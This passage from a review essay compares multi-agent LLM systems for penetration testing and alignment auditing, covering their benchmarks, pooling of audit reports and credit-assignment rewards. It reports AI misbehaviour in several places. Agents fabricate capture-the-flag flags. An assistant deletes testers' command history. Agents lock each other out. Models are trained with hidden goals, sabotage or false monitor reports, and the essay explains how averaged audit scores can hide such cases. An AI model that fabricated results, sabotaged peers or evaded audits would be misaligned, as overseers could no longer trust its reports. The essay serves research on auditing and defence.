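- The execution agent runs the command in an isolated container and returns a status, the raw output and any error.
- The evaluation agent receives only the command and its result. It returns a few sentences on what happened, whether this matched the expectation and what to try next, and the planner starts again from there.

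In the web shop, agent C mistakenly reported sample addresses as a leak. It would have caught the mistake if it had first written down a specific prediction, that a second customer would see an address entered by the first, because that prediction would have failed. A vaguer prediction, such as "the page will show addresses", would have come true despite the mistake. Running a command confirms only the claim that the planner wrote down, so someone has to check that this claim amounts to a vulnerability.

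The evaluation agent sees none of the earlier steps, so the planner's earlier reasoning can't influence it. But the agent also can't notice when an earlier step, such as changing a password, caused the result. It isn't fully independent either, because all of Co-RedTeam's agents run on the same model.

The planner both designs the attack and reports whether it succeeded. This did little harm in the experiments because the benchmarks' own scoring determined success, but a real product has no such scoring. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* shows the risk of relying on an agent's own claim of success. It used *capture-the-flag challenges*, deliberately vulnerable systems that each hide a secret string, the flag, which proves that an attacker got in. Of the 13 purpose-built frameworks tested, 8 reported a made-up flag at least once. A team that tests a real product therefore needs an arbiter that repeats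 the successful steps on a fresh copy of the target.

### What removing Co-RedTeam's parts shows

He and colleagues removed one component at a time and measured success on three benchmarks. Without execution, the success rate fell from 59.1% to 17.5% on Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges, and from 60.0% to 12.5% on the exploitation tasks of BountyBench. They take this as confirmation that feedback from execution is indispensable. It is, but the drop combines two effects, because a team that can't run commands can neither check its claims nor carry out the attack that the benchmark scores.

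Removing the validation agent gives a clearer result, because the team can still attack without it. Success fell from 60.0% to 42.5% on BountyBench's exploitation tasks and from 59.1% to 52.3% on Cybench. Each command takes time and changes what the planner tries next, so it makes sense to catch malformed commands before they run.

The evidence for the critique agent is weak. Removing the agent lowered the share of BountyBench's detection tasks that the team solved from 12.5% to 10.0%. Scores on this benchmark move in steps of 2.5 points, so the difference is probably a single task. Even with the critique agent, only 14.3% of the vulnerabilities that Co-RedTeam reported there counted as correct. That is far better than the best single agent's 2.4%, but someone reading the reports would still have to discard about six out of seven. Some of the discarded reports may describe real weaknesses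 that the benchmark doesn't list.

### Who may write to the shared record

Incalmo's record holds facts about one network. Co-RedTeam also has a long-term memory of vulnerability patterns, strategies and useful commands, which a language model extracts from finished tasks. Because these lessons are general, a wrong entry may affect many later tests.

*When LLMs Team Up* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes CAESAR, a system that limits this danger by separating working notes from lasting knowledge. In each round, a "detective" gathers evidence, a "strategist" forms hypotheses, a "general" chooses a plan and executors carry it out. They all post to a *workspace* that lasts for one round, and access tokens let each agent write only to its own part. A validator then reads the whole workspace and copies what it considers reliable into a permanent *knowledge base*, and the system discards the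 rest.

Only the validator can write to the knowledge base, and the other agents read a frozen copy of it during each round. This prevents a common problem with shared records, in which two agents work from different versions in the same round. Each message follows a fixed format that includes its sender, recipient and type, the items it refers to, and a hash, which is a short code computed from the content so that later changes can be detected. The validator still has to judge the content.

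It does so by giving each item *a* a score between 0 and 1:

s(a) = α₁ · Rep(a) + α₂ · Con(a) + α₃ · Util(a)

Rep is 1 if repeating the action gives exactly the same output, and 0 otherwise. Con measures how closely the item resembles entries already in the knowledge base, and Util measures how much the item contributed to the round's outcome. The weights α₁, α₂ and α₃ add up to 1, and an item enters the knowledge base if its score reaches a threshold.

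A weighted sum lets high values for Con and Util make up for a failure to reproduce. Suppose the weights are 0.4 for reproduction and 0.3 each for Con and Util, and the threshold is 0.5. An item that nobody can reproduce can still score 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 and be accepted. Con also favours items that resemble what the team already believes, so one mistaken entry makes similar mistakes more likely to pass. It would be safer to require reproduction first and use Con and Util only to choose among reproducible items.

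Qi and colleagues assume that all agents cooperate and that none are deceptive or compromised. The knowledge base has only one validator, so it has no protection if that validator is faulty. The filtering is still valuable. In one challenge they describe in detail, the agents ran 934 commands and recorded 982 pieces of evidence. The final audit kept roughly a fifth of each (209 commands and 198 pieces of evidence) as support for the conclusion.

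*DoGNAVY-Exploit* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) filters what reaches the planner as well as what enters the record. Its "route planner" chooses broad approaches and does not need to read the executors' command logs. Other planners turn each approach into small goals for executors to test. A controller accepts progress only if the running target provides evidence of it. The route planner then receives the verified conclusion and a brief summary of the evidence.

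The shared memory in DoGNAVY-Exploit also stores failed assumptions, so that other executors don't repeat them. These entries should be checked at least as carefully as successes, because a false success usually comes to light when the next step fails, whereas a false "this doesn't work" can make the team abandon a viable attack path permanently. This mistake is easy to make because a wrong command looks much like a target that isn't vulnerable, and Singer and colleagues found that agents often chose the right task but got the command wrong.

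### Keeping several attack paths open

A planner can get stuck on one attack path, and the four systems guard against this to different degrees. Incalmo's attack graph uses the current record to work out the possible paths whenever the planner queries it. In the Equifax run, the planner made no progress through the first web server and moved on to the second. But the graph doesn't force the planner to look for alternatives, and in some trials the planner stopped after reaching one critical file or host.

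Co-RedTeam keeps a written plan that marks each step as planned, in progress, done or blocked. When a step is blocked, the planner must insert a corrective step and revise any later steps that no longer make sense. The team runs one step at a time, so alternatives have to wait. Requiring a corrective step probably also favours repairing the current path over abandoning it.

CAESAR's strategist proposes several hypotheses. The general scores each by its estimated chance of success, minus a penalty for the expected tokens, time and risk of detection. The strategist and general can exchange a limited number of proposals and revisions, and if they still disagree, the general chooses the plan with the highest score. This simple agreement rule can't stall as the prompted agents of Berdoz and colleagues did. However, the losing hypotheses disappear at the end of the round unless the validator saves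 something from them.

Only DoGNAVY-Exploit is built to pursue different paths at once. Its route planner maintains up to three paths, each with its own executor, and decides which to continue, merge, revise or end. Parallel executors can interfere with each other if they share a target, just as agents A and B might lock each other out of the shop's login page. Each path should therefore have its own copy of the target where possible.

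### When extra roles help

The table compares teams with single agents that ran on the same model. In the last row, a challenge counts as solved if the system solved it in at least one of three runs.

| Comparison | Model | Team | Single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singer and colleagues, company networks | Sonnet 4 | 37 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| He and colleagues, Cybench | Gemini 3 Pro | 63.7% | 47.8% |
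| Qi and colleagues, runs on 25 challenges | GPT-5 | 56 of 125 | 12 of 125 |
| Wang and colleagues, Cybench | GLM-5.2 | 39 of 40 | 35 of 40 |
| Bouchari and colleagues, web challenges | GPT-5 | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

In each of the first four rows, the team had something besides extra roles, so the comparisons are weaker evidence for teams than they appear. Incalmo and its rival had the same time limit, but Incalmo also had ready-made programs and a library of known attacks. Its advantage shows the value of good tools and a simple interface for the planner, but not that several language models work better than one.

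Co-RedTeam averaged 320 seconds per task on Cybench, about as long as the best single agent, but it could draw on its long-term memory. With the older Gemini 2.5 Pro and no memory, it solved 40.0% of BountyBench's exploitation tasks, while two single agents solved 40.0% and 42.5%. On Cybench it was still well ahead without memory, at 50.0% against 31.8%. Memory thus accounts for all of the team's advantage on BountyBench and about a third of it on Cybench.

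Qi and colleagues' claim that the budgets were matched is hard to accept. CAESAR ran its own commands, while a person typed in the single agent's commands and copied back the results. Both had a one-hour limit, but some of the average times listed for the single agent exceed it, the longest at 85.9 minutes. CAESAR also attempted each challenge five times and carried its knowledge base from one attempt to the next. On the reverse-engineering challenges, its success rate rose from almost zero in the first attempt to about 80% in the fifth. The single agent solved none of these with GPT-5, so CAESAR did about as badly before its knowledge base had filled up.

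Wang and colleagues gave each system eight hours per Cybench task. A team with three executors can do far more work in that time than a single agent, so equal hours don't mean equal budgets. They also ran 225 tasks from ExploitGym, a harder benchmark, and their agent team solved 79 with eight hours per task. In a published result on the full set, a single agent using the same model solved 39 with six hours per task. Wang and colleagues consider hours a poor basis for comparison because model providers differ in speed.

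Bouchari and colleagues come closest to a fair test. They ran a single agent, an agent with an evaluator, and a team with a planner, an executor and an evaluator. All three used GPT-5, the same tools and a limit of 50 steps. The evaluator's calls didn't count as steps, which favours the teams a little. Each design solved 19 of the 30 challenges at least once.

The teams were more consistent across runs, though. The single agent solved 12 of the 30 challenges in all three runs, the pair solved 14 and the full team solved 16. Over all 90 runs, the single agent succeeded 45 times and the full team 53 times. The average cost per challenge fell from $0.90 to $0.59 because the team took fewer steps and gave up earlier on hopeless attempts, but the time per challenge rose from 337 to 926 seconds. With only 30 challenges, the gain in reliability could be partly due to chance.

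Judging from the logs, a planner seems to have helped in two ways. A plan makes an agent less likely to drift, as the single agent did in one run when it found a way past a page's input filter and then spent its remaining steps searching the site's image files for the flag. A plan also lets the evaluator check each command against it. Without a plan, the evaluator judged commands in isolation, and on challenges that the two agents failed to solve, they tended to get stuck in loops of rejection and retry.

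The planner couldn't supply insight that the team lacked. It identified the right kind of vulnerability in 23 of the 30 challenges, and the team exploited 19 of these. No team, whatever its design, recognised the vulnerability in the other seven. Other failures occurred because the agents had no browser and ran only one command at a time. Running commands singly rules out vulnerabilities that appear only when two requests arrive together. Parallel agents might help with those, if one of them realises what is needed.

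General-purpose coding agents also did well against specialised systems in two comparisons. Bouchari and colleagues ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, once per challenge with the Opus 4.5 model. It solved 19 challenges, whereas their full team solved about 18 in an average run. Claude Code cost about twice as much but didn't require anyone to design a team. In *Hackers or Hallucinators?*, which ran 15 systems on one DeepSeek model, two coding agents with short prompts scored higher than most of the purpose-built frameworks. Three single-agent frameworks were among the top six on easy and medium tasks. On hard tasks, teams mostly used fewer tokens per call, because each agent carried only part of the context. These systems mostly kept their own step limits, so the ranking doesn't isolate the effect of adding agents.

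The model often matters more than how the agents are organised. When Bouchari and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 in their single agent, it solved 19 challenges instead of 9, a far larger change than any they got by adding roles. Both models are now old, and a role that keeps a weak model on task may be unnecessary with a stronger one.

An extra role seems worth adding when it contributes something the first agent lacks, such as a reliable tool, a fresh context for a long task, or a test on a clean copy of the target. Another agent that runs the same model on the same text is likely to add mainly cost. For a short web test, a team should start with one agent and add roles only when repeated runs show an improvement at the same total spending.

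### Success measured, scope assumed

All of these works measure success, and several also measure time, cost or reliability, but none lists actions outside the scope among its main measures. Singer and colleagues count critical assets, and He and colleagues report success rates, precision and running time. Qi and colleagues include a risk budget, but it covers the risk that a defender detects the attack. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* reviews how the field evaluates such systems and describes three groups of measures: task completion, resource consumption and the agent's reasoning patterns. A team could do well on most of these measures even if it solved every challenge by attacking a neighbouring test machine outside the scope.

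Some designs include rules for the agents. Bouchari and colleagues told their agents not to browse the host machine's file system, but they don't report how often an agent tried. Co-RedTeam instructs its planner not to manage infrastructure or run destructive commands unless the task requires it. A low violation rate would be evidence that such instructions work, and the logs needed to calculate it presumably exist.

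Singer and colleagues found that Caldera, a conventional attack tool they tested for comparison, frequently attacked the machine it was running from. PentestGPT, an assistant whose suggestions a person typed in, often tried to "cover its tracks" by deleting the command history on the testers' own computer. The researchers count both as irrelevant tasks, meaning wasted effort, and don't treat them as a matter of scope. For the people running a test, deleting the history is worse than wasted effort because it destroys the evidence they need to check what the agent did.

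Incalmo's fixed tasks would make the scope fairly easy to enforce. They limit what the planner can do but not where, so "move to the supplier's server" would be a valid request. However, the orchestrator sees every task before it runs, so a short program could compare the hosts involved with a list of permitted ones, then reject and count any task that involves a host not on the list. Co-RedTeam's agents write free-form commands and scripts, in which an address can be hard to spot, so a network rule is the more reliable check for them. It should log each blocked connection so that the testers can count the attempts.

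## Alignment auditing agents: independent investigations pooled at the end

In Incalmo and Co-RedTeam, the planner sees each result as it arrives and uses it to choose the next step. Testers can also keep their agents apart and combine the reports only after every agent has finished. Anthropic tried this in 2025 with agents for *alignment auditing*, the search for hidden or unintended behaviour in an AI model. Each finding is a claim about how the target, a language model, behaves, for example that it flatters users or pursues a concealed goal.

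### Three agents and the flaws planted for them

Nobody has a complete list of a real model's flaws, so it is hard to tell how many an audit missed. To address this, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) proposed *auditing games*, in which one group trains a model to have a known flaw and another group tries to find it. In the paper's game, the model's hidden goal was to exploit errors in the reward model, the program that scores a model's answers during training. One of these errors was a preference for recipes with chocolate. Three of four human teams uncovered the goal. A human team can play only once, because afterwards it knows the answer, but researchers can restart an agent from the same state as often as they like.

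*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Marks, Bricken and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces three auditing agents. The *investigator* plays the game described above and wins if it uncovers the hidden goal. It can chat with the target, search the target's training data and use interpretability tools, which inspect the target's internal computations. In one run, these tools led the investigator to suspect that the target recommended bottled water too often, which it then checked and confirmed.

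The *evaluation agent* has a narrower task. Researchers describe a behaviour, and the agent writes and runs a test for it. A test succeeds if it distinguishes a model with the behaviour from one without it, and 88% of runs produced a successful test. Most of the failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours.

The *breadth-first red-teaming agent* holds hundreds of conversations with the target in parallel and looks for anything worrying. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. According to Boyer's (2025) reading-group notes, the agent tried each of 255 starting instructions twice, and a filter kept the 60 most concerning conversations. A person then has to read these. Boyer also notes that the researchers had planted the ten behaviours through the target's system instructions, which the agent sometimes used to uncover them. This shortcut would not exist for a flaw that came from training,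 so the score of 7 out of 10 may be somewhat high.

### From ten reports to one answer

A single investigation won the game 13% of the time. Marks and colleagues found that the investigator tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. They then ran many investigations in parallel and had another agent combine the findings, which raised the success rate to 42%, the headline figure in their announcement.

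The procedure, as far as Marks and colleagues and Boyer describe it, goes as follows.

1. Many copies of the investigator start from the same state, with the same target and tools. They have no contact with one another, and each takes between three and eight hours.
2. Each copy hands over a report of what it found.
3. The pooling agent receives ten of these reports, chosen at random.
4. It works from them towards an answer of its own.

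Neither account mentions a vote or a formula for weighing conflicting reports, so the pooling agent presumably relies on its own judgement, as an arbiter would. It may also be able to investigate the target itself, since Boyer writes that it *starts* with the ten reports.

A little arithmetic shows how much depends on the pooling. If independent runs each succeed with probability 0.1, then ten runs contain at least one success with probability

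1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

At the investigator's actual success rate of 0.13, the chance that at least one of ten independent runs is correct is 1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.75. Independence is a fair assumption because all the runs faced the same target and none could influence another. About three quarters of the pools should therefore have contained a correct report, but the pooling agent succeeded only 42% of the time. In roughly a third of all attempts, it seems to have received a correct report and still answered wrongly.

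By the same calculation, about 25% of ten-report pools should contain no correct report, 37% exactly one, and 38% two or more. A majority vote would discard nearly all correct findings and win less than one game in a thousand. A rule that accepted only findings made by at least two investigators could win at most 38% of games. The pooling agent did slightly better, so it may have accepted some correct findings that only one investigator had made, either by recognising them or through its own follow-up work. The margin is small enough to be chance.

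A finding from only one investigator is more likely to be accepted when reports are pooled if it comes with evidence. An investigator could submit the claim, the conversation that supports it and the steps needed to repeat it. The pooling agent could then test each distinct claim on the target before comparing them. This is practical with ten reports, and a correct claim would no longer need support from a second investigator.

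These scores are from mid-2025 and were probably a bit high even then, because Marks and colleagues developed the investigator on the same game they used to test it. They also warn that the planted flaws may not resemble real ones.

### What separation protects and what it costs

Separate runs preserve variety because no agent can adopt another's first guess. If one of ten investigators fixates on bottled water, the false lead wastes one run instead of ten. Separation also stops agents from passing each other a trick for fooling the scorer, though several copies of one model can still discover the same trick independently.

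This protection means that Anthropic's agents repeat work, because each investigation has to learn about the target from scratch. Ten investigations use between 30 and 80 hours of agent time in total, but they run in parallel, so the testers get all ten reports within about eight hours.

It is a greater loss that nobody can build on a partial result. Suppose that winning the game takes two steps. An agent first has to notice some odd behaviour, which it does with probability 0.3, and then trace it to the hidden goal, which it does with probability 1/3. A separate run succeeds with probability 0.1, so ten of them contain a success with probability 0.65, as before. If the agents shared what they noticed after the first step, at least one would have noticed the odd behaviour with probability 1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97. All ten could then try to trace it, and at least one would succeed with probability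 1 − (2/3)¹⁰ ≈ 0.98. The team's overall chance would be

0.97 × 0.98 ≈ 0.95

But this assumes that the agents can tell a real lead from a false one. Suppose all ten drop their own work to follow the first lead anyone posts, and half of such leads are false. The chance of success is then 0.5 × 0.98 = 0.49, which is worse than keeping the agents apart. So sharing during the search, as Anthropic's 45 agents did when looking for software vulnerabilities, makes most sense when leads are easy to check. Leads in an alignment audit are often hard to check, because a model may show a behaviour only to certain users or on certain topics.

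A pooling agent that investigates further can recover part of the loss by following up half-finished leads from any report. But it can do this only once, after all the separate runs have used up their budgets.

### When more runs stop helping

A run's chance of success varies enormously between flaws, although the calculation with 0.1 treats it as constant. Repetition doesn't help with a flaw that the agent can't find at all. Boyer reports that in a variant of the investigator's task, the agent had 50 runs at each of ten planted behaviours and failed to identify two of them: hard-coding answers to pass software tests and deliberately doing poor research. If each run had had a 10% chance of identifying a given behaviour, the probability of all 50 missing it would have been 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005, so the true chance per run was probably far lower for these two.

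Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) provide much better data on this in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, not to confess. An investigator running on a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each target and submitted ten guesses. A run counted as a success if another model judged that any guess matched the hidden behaviour. The researchers repeated every combination of target and tools 16 times to get reliable success rates.

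With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs, but its success was very uneven across targets. If its chance had been 35.5% on every target, ten runs would all fail only about 1% of the time. In the March 2026 summary of *AuditBench*, however, the chat-only agent found a hidden opposition to AI regulation in 0% of runs on one type of target, so extra chat-only runs, however many, would probably not have helped. With a tool that describes a model's internal activity in words, the agent found the same behaviour in 88% of runs.

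The investigator also found different things with different tools. When it could read transcripts from Petri, another auditing tool, its overall success rate fell slightly, to 30.9%, but it recognised excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without Petri. It recognised a hidden concern with animal welfare in 37 runs with Petri and 60 without. A tester with ten runs should therefore vary the tools between them, even if one tool has the best average success rate.

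In the most effective tools, a second model wrote a diverse batch of prompts within a single run, collected all the target's responses and passed them to the investigator. The best of these tools raised the success rate to 58.0%, while the same technique without the second model did no better than chat. Sheshadri and colleagues explain that agents on their own often tried a useful tool only five to ten times before going back to ordinary conversation. Most of the gain from batches came on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. The gain largely disappeared on models trained on demonstrations and then penalised for confessing.

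Pooling runs doesn't fill gaps that come from the auditing model itself, because every run shares them. *ANCHOR* (2026), which extends automated audits to agents that work on a command line, needed auditors to play malicious users. Existing auditing agents either refused or failed to get the target to do anything harmful, which made estimates of catastrophic risk too optimistic.

### A correct finding among 2,100 transcripts

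When more reports are pooled, it is more likely that at least one agent has found the flaw, but the finding is also easier to overlook. Anthropic's audits of new models now produce far more than ten reports. These audits use a version of Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), in which an auditing agent turns each starting instruction into a conversation with the target model, and the tool scores the transcripts.

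Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested this process on five models. Three had learned to sabotage work at Anthropic but not to conceal it, and two were benign. The tool generated about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions. It then summarised them in a report and averaged their scores. The report and the averages clearly exposed only one of the three saboteurs.

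The transcripts from the other two included acts of sabotage and explicit statements of intent, and the summaries and scores of individual transcripts almost always flagged them. Treutlein and colleagues found that this evidence got lost when the tool combined thousands of transcripts, many of which showed milder misbehaviour. Averaging can hide a few severe cases in this way. If 1,995 transcripts score 2 out of 10 for sabotage and five score 10, the average is 2.02, which is too close to 2 to stand out.

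Bowman, who has the same role in Anthropic's real audits, did not know which models were which. He read some of the highest-scoring transcripts and identified all five models correctly within the two hours allowed. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model. One of the benign models had also produced an alarming transcript, in which it gave a clearly false report while acting as a monitor, so reading the highest-scoring transcripts wasn't enough. But Bowman could find no further clear sabotage by that model. He used the pool to choose what to examine and then looked for more evidence, which seems a better rule than averaging or believing every alarm.

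The test was harder because both benign models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do. Compared with a released model, all three saboteurs would have been identified by the averages alone. But the test was easier than it would have been with saboteurs trained to hide, which might have left no incriminating transcripts.

### Keeping every finding

The simplest way to protect a finding that only one investigator makes is to keep everything any investigator reports. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) did this with five models that looked for defects in the tests used to evaluate AI agents. The best single model found 13 of 24 known defects. The five together found 20, and each found some that the others missed. Auditing 50 tasks with all five took less than 12 minutes and cost under $15.

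The search used few resources, but somebody has to check the results. On another benchmark, an audit of 200 tasks produced 114 likely findings. The benchmark's maintainers confirmed some and were still reviewing the rest when the discussion period ended. Keeping every finding shifts the difficulty from the pooling agent to whoever verifies the findings, so it works best where a program can reproduce them automatically.

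A more capable pooling agent may not help much. *DeepFact* (2026) tested a similar setup with agents that check factual claims. Each agent judged the claims alone, and then one agent reviewed another's verdicts alongside its own. The reviewed verdicts were more accurate than those of the agent under review, but it made little difference whether a stronger agent reviewed a weaker one or the reverse. This suggests that the available evidence limited accuracy more than the reviewer's skill did.

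That seems to conflict with the saboteur test, where the evidence was available but the summary lost it, though the tasks were very different. A reviewer in *DeepFact* had two verdicts on a stated claim, whereas Anthropic's tool had to decide which of some 2,100 transcripts mattered without knowing what flaw to look for. It is probably better to improve the investigators when there are only a handful of reports on a precise question. With thousands of transcripts and an open question, it makes more sense to work on ranking the transcripts and repeating the most alarming results.

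## Anthropic's 45-agent search for software vulnerabilities

In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 45 testing agents searched 15 open-source software projects for vulnerabilities and could talk to one another throughout, unlike Anthropic's auditing agents, which had no contact until they had finished. Each testing agent had its own virtual machine, a simulated computer that kept its work separate from the others', and all of them could post to a shared forum. They received the same instructions, had no planner to assign work, and had to review one another's findings. A separate arbiter agent made the final decision on whether each submitted vulnerability was new and valid.

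Anthropic compared this team with its usual method, in which independent agents each search a section of code chosen for them. It ran both methods with two of its models, Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8.

### What the findings cost

With Mythos Preview, the team found 266 vulnerabilities and the independent agents found 21. The team also used about four times as many tokens.

| Mythos Preview | Findings | Tokens | Tokens per finding |
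|---|---|---|---|
| Team, all findings | 266 | 27 million | about 102,000 |
| Independent agents | 21 | 6.5 million | about 310,000 |
| Team, core directories only | about 133 | 27 million | about 203,000 |

By the first two rows, the team was three times as efficient as the independent agents. But the independent agents had to concentrate on each project's core directories, while the team could look anywhere and made roughly half of its findings outside the core. Code outside the core often gets less scrutiny, so it may have contained more vulnerabilities that were easy to find. The team's advantage therefore comes partly from the freedom to look there, which Anthropic could also have given the independent agents.

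When only core findings count, Anthropic considers the two methods comparable in tokens per finding. The team used 203,000 tokens per core finding, a third less than the independent agents' 310,000, even though its 27 million tokens include whatever it spent outside the core. But these figures are based on few findings. The team found vulnerabilities at a roughly constant rate, so after 6.5 million tokens it would have had about 64, some 32 of them in the core, compared with the independent agents' 21. If findings arrive at random, the difference between those two core counts has a standard deviation of about √(32 + 21) ≈ 7, so a difference of 11 could easily be chance. The experiment is compatible with the team having no advantage in the core and also with it having a fairly large one.

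Only 12 vulnerabilities appeared in both sets, and Anthropic calls the methods largely complementary. But the independent agents found only 21 in total, so the team's 266 included more than half of them. Running the independent agents as well added only nine vulnerabilities and used about 720,000 tokens for each. With another 6.5 million tokens, about the same total, the team would have found about 64 more if its rate had held. The nine may still have been worth the money, because a flaw in core code can affect every user of a project.

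The overlap also gives a rough idea of how much remained hidden. The team found 12 of the independent agents' 21 vulnerabilities, or 57%. If those 21 were a fair sample of what agents can find in the core, the team's 133 core findings were also about 57% of the total, which would then be

133 × 21 / 12 ≈ 233

Together, the two methods found about 142 of these. The true total is probably higher than estimated, because both kinds of agent tend to find the easy vulnerabilities first, which inflates the overlap. A testing team could use this estimate to decide when to stop.

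With Opus 4.8, the team found 41 vulnerabilities and the independent agents found 14, including 3 that the team also found. The team had the same forum, peer review and arbiter as the Mythos Preview team, but found far fewer vulnerabilities.

### Why the comparison doesn't isolate teamwork

Unlike the independent agents, the team could communicate, chose its own places to search, ran for longer and reviewed its own findings. Any of these differences could have raised the total. To isolate the effect of communication, Anthropic would have to run 45 agents with the same instructions, arbiter and token limit, and switch off only the forum.

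Others are similarly cautious about the result. Anderson concludes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that teams and individual agents find similar numbers of vulnerabilities once token use is taken into account. Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) say in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* that the experiment leaves the efficiency gain from communication unclear.

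Park and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison on other tasks, with the same model and the same resources per agent. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player must work out, teams of five completed 8.0% of games. The best of five separate agents completed 2.2%, and matching the team would have taken 33 separate agents. By the end, the team had used nearly twice as many tokens as five separate agents. Below about 400,000 output tokens per agent, the separate agents did better, because coordination uses tokens early and improves results only later.

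Communication didn't always help. Teams of two did no better than two separate attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks where the feedback may not reliably show which partial solution is better. Park and colleagues suggest that agents need a way to check whether another agent's discovery is an improvement. Agents can make this check when a reported vulnerability is reproducible.

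### Specialists, a forum and an arbiter

The independent agents divided the search by location. In the team, agents built their own tools and came to specialise in types of vulnerability. Agents with different specialisms can read the same file without duplicating work. In the web shop, for example, one agent might check whether customers can see each other's orders while another checks how the shop handles malformed input.

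A drawback of letting agents choose their own specialisms is that no agent is responsible for any particular part of the code. Anthropic notes that the team could concentrate wherever it expected the easiest finds. That produces a high count, but code that looks unpromising to every specialist may go unread. An owner who wants assurance about one critical component should assign an agent to it.

The forum was the team's shared record, and the arbiter gave the agents a reason to read it. If only new findings count, an agent gains nothing by resubmitting another agent's discovery and has to look elsewhere.

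It can be hard to judge whether a finding is new, because reports that look different may have the same cause. Suppose agent A reports that customers can open each other's order pages, and agent B reports the same problem with invoices. One missing check in shared code may cause both. A practical test is to repair the flaw behind A's report on a fresh copy of the shop and then repeat B's steps. The arbiter should count one finding if B's attack no longer works and two if it still does.

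The arbiter should decide whether a report is valid before deciding whether it is new. Otherwise it could reject a correct report as a duplicate of an earlier one that got the details wrong. Anthropic's account doesn't explain how its arbiter made either decision, and the totals presumably depend on both. Peer review can catch some mistakes beforehand, but Anthropic's separate tests with lying sources and hidden information showed that agents are uneven judges of each other's reports.

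The agents in this search barely depended on one another, so if one missed a vulnerability, the others could carry on. Anthropic also had teams build a computer game, where the agents' changes to the code could conflict. In teams of 80, agents on the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes respectively, most of which never made it into the game. Agents on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview mostly avoided conflict by keeping to their own files. Only those on Sonnet 5 shared files and still completed most of their changes. Assigning roles, or making one agent the chief executive, made little difference.

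Penetration testing lies between these two tasks, since an attack path through a network can depend on an earlier agent's success. Anderson therefore expects coordination to matter more in real attacks than in the search for isolated flaws. One agent may find half of an attack path and not recognise it until another agent asks about the other half.

### Measuring what each agent adds

The team's common objective can be written as the number of distinct valid findings within the scope. If Fᵢ is the set of such findings that agent i made, a team S has the total

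G(S) = | ⋃ Fᵢ |, taken over all agents i in S

The union ensures that a vulnerability found by three agents counts once. An agent's contribution is the team's total minus the total without that agent:

Dᵢ = G(S) − G(S without i)

This is the *difference reward*. Suppose agent A finds vulnerabilities 1, 2 and 3, agent B finds 2 and 3, and agent C finds 4. The team's total is four.

| Agent | Findings | Total without this agent | Contribution |
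|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 2, 3 | 4 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 3 | 1 |

B has twice as many findings as C, but C gets a higher difference reward because the team would have missed vulnerability 4 without it. B can raise its own reward only by finding something that nobody else has, so the reward encourages agents to spread out.

Difference rewards are older than language models. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* calls one version the "wonderful life utility", since it measures how the group's result would change if an agent "had never existed". It recommends such rewards over giving every agent the team's total, because agents often learn poorly from a shared total. If the results of 45 agents vary independently and by similar amounts, each agent accounts for only 1/45 of the variance in the total, and noise from the other 44 hides the effect of anything it does differently.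 A difference reward removes most of this noise.

It also aligns the agent's interests with the team's. The total without agent i should not depend on anything i does, so i can increase its reward only by increasing the team's total. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* states this as a general property of difference rewards.

### Where the difference reward misleads

The contributions in the example add up to two, although the team found four vulnerabilities. Nobody gets credit for 2 and 3 because A and B both found them, and removing just one of these agents would lose neither vulnerability. If A had found only 2 and 3, both agents would have scored zero, and a tester who removed both for that reason would have lost those two vulnerabilities. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) treats an agent with a contribution of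 zero or less as redundant or harmful, but here each agent is redundant only as long as the other stays.

B may also have been useful because it found vulnerabilities 2 and 3 independently, which provided evidence that A's reports were valid. The count leaves out this benefit. If the team needs such confirmation before it accepts a finding, removing B could also remove 2 and 3 from the total.

The biggest problem is calculating what the total would have been without a given agent. The table's figures come from removing that agent's findings and counting again, which ignores its influence on the other agents. If C found vulnerability 4 because of a tip from B, the recount still gives B no credit.

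A recount can reward sabotage. Suppose A locks B out of the login page, so B never finds 2 and 3. The team's total is still four, but A's contribution rises from one to three. The guarantee about interests fails here because A has changed what the team would supposedly have achieved without it. This kind of sabotage is plausible, since agents in another of Anthropic's experiments locked each other out of a server when their instructions conflicted. Anderson warns more generally that if trainers reward agents for their share of the work, the agents may claim credit deceptively or hide their work so that others can't use it.

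Running the whole search again without A would solve this, because B would then find 2 and 3. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) points out that calculating the difference reward requires either complete knowledge of how the team's reward arises or a simulator that can be reset. A sandboxed target provides such a simulator, but repeating Anthropic's search 45 times, leaving out a different agent each time, would take about 1.2 billion tokens, and chance differences between runs might still hide a single agent's effect.

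Measuring an agent's contribution also requires deciding what would replace it in the comparison. The 45 agents averaged 600,000 tokens and about six findings each. An agent that adds one finding contributes more than no agent, but an ordinary replacement would probably have added more.

Assigning credit by difference rewards has so far shown a small measured benefit for language-model teams. In *Collaborative Multi-Agent Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning* (2026), using this method instead of simple averaging raised the score on the strictest measure from 0.39 to 0.40.

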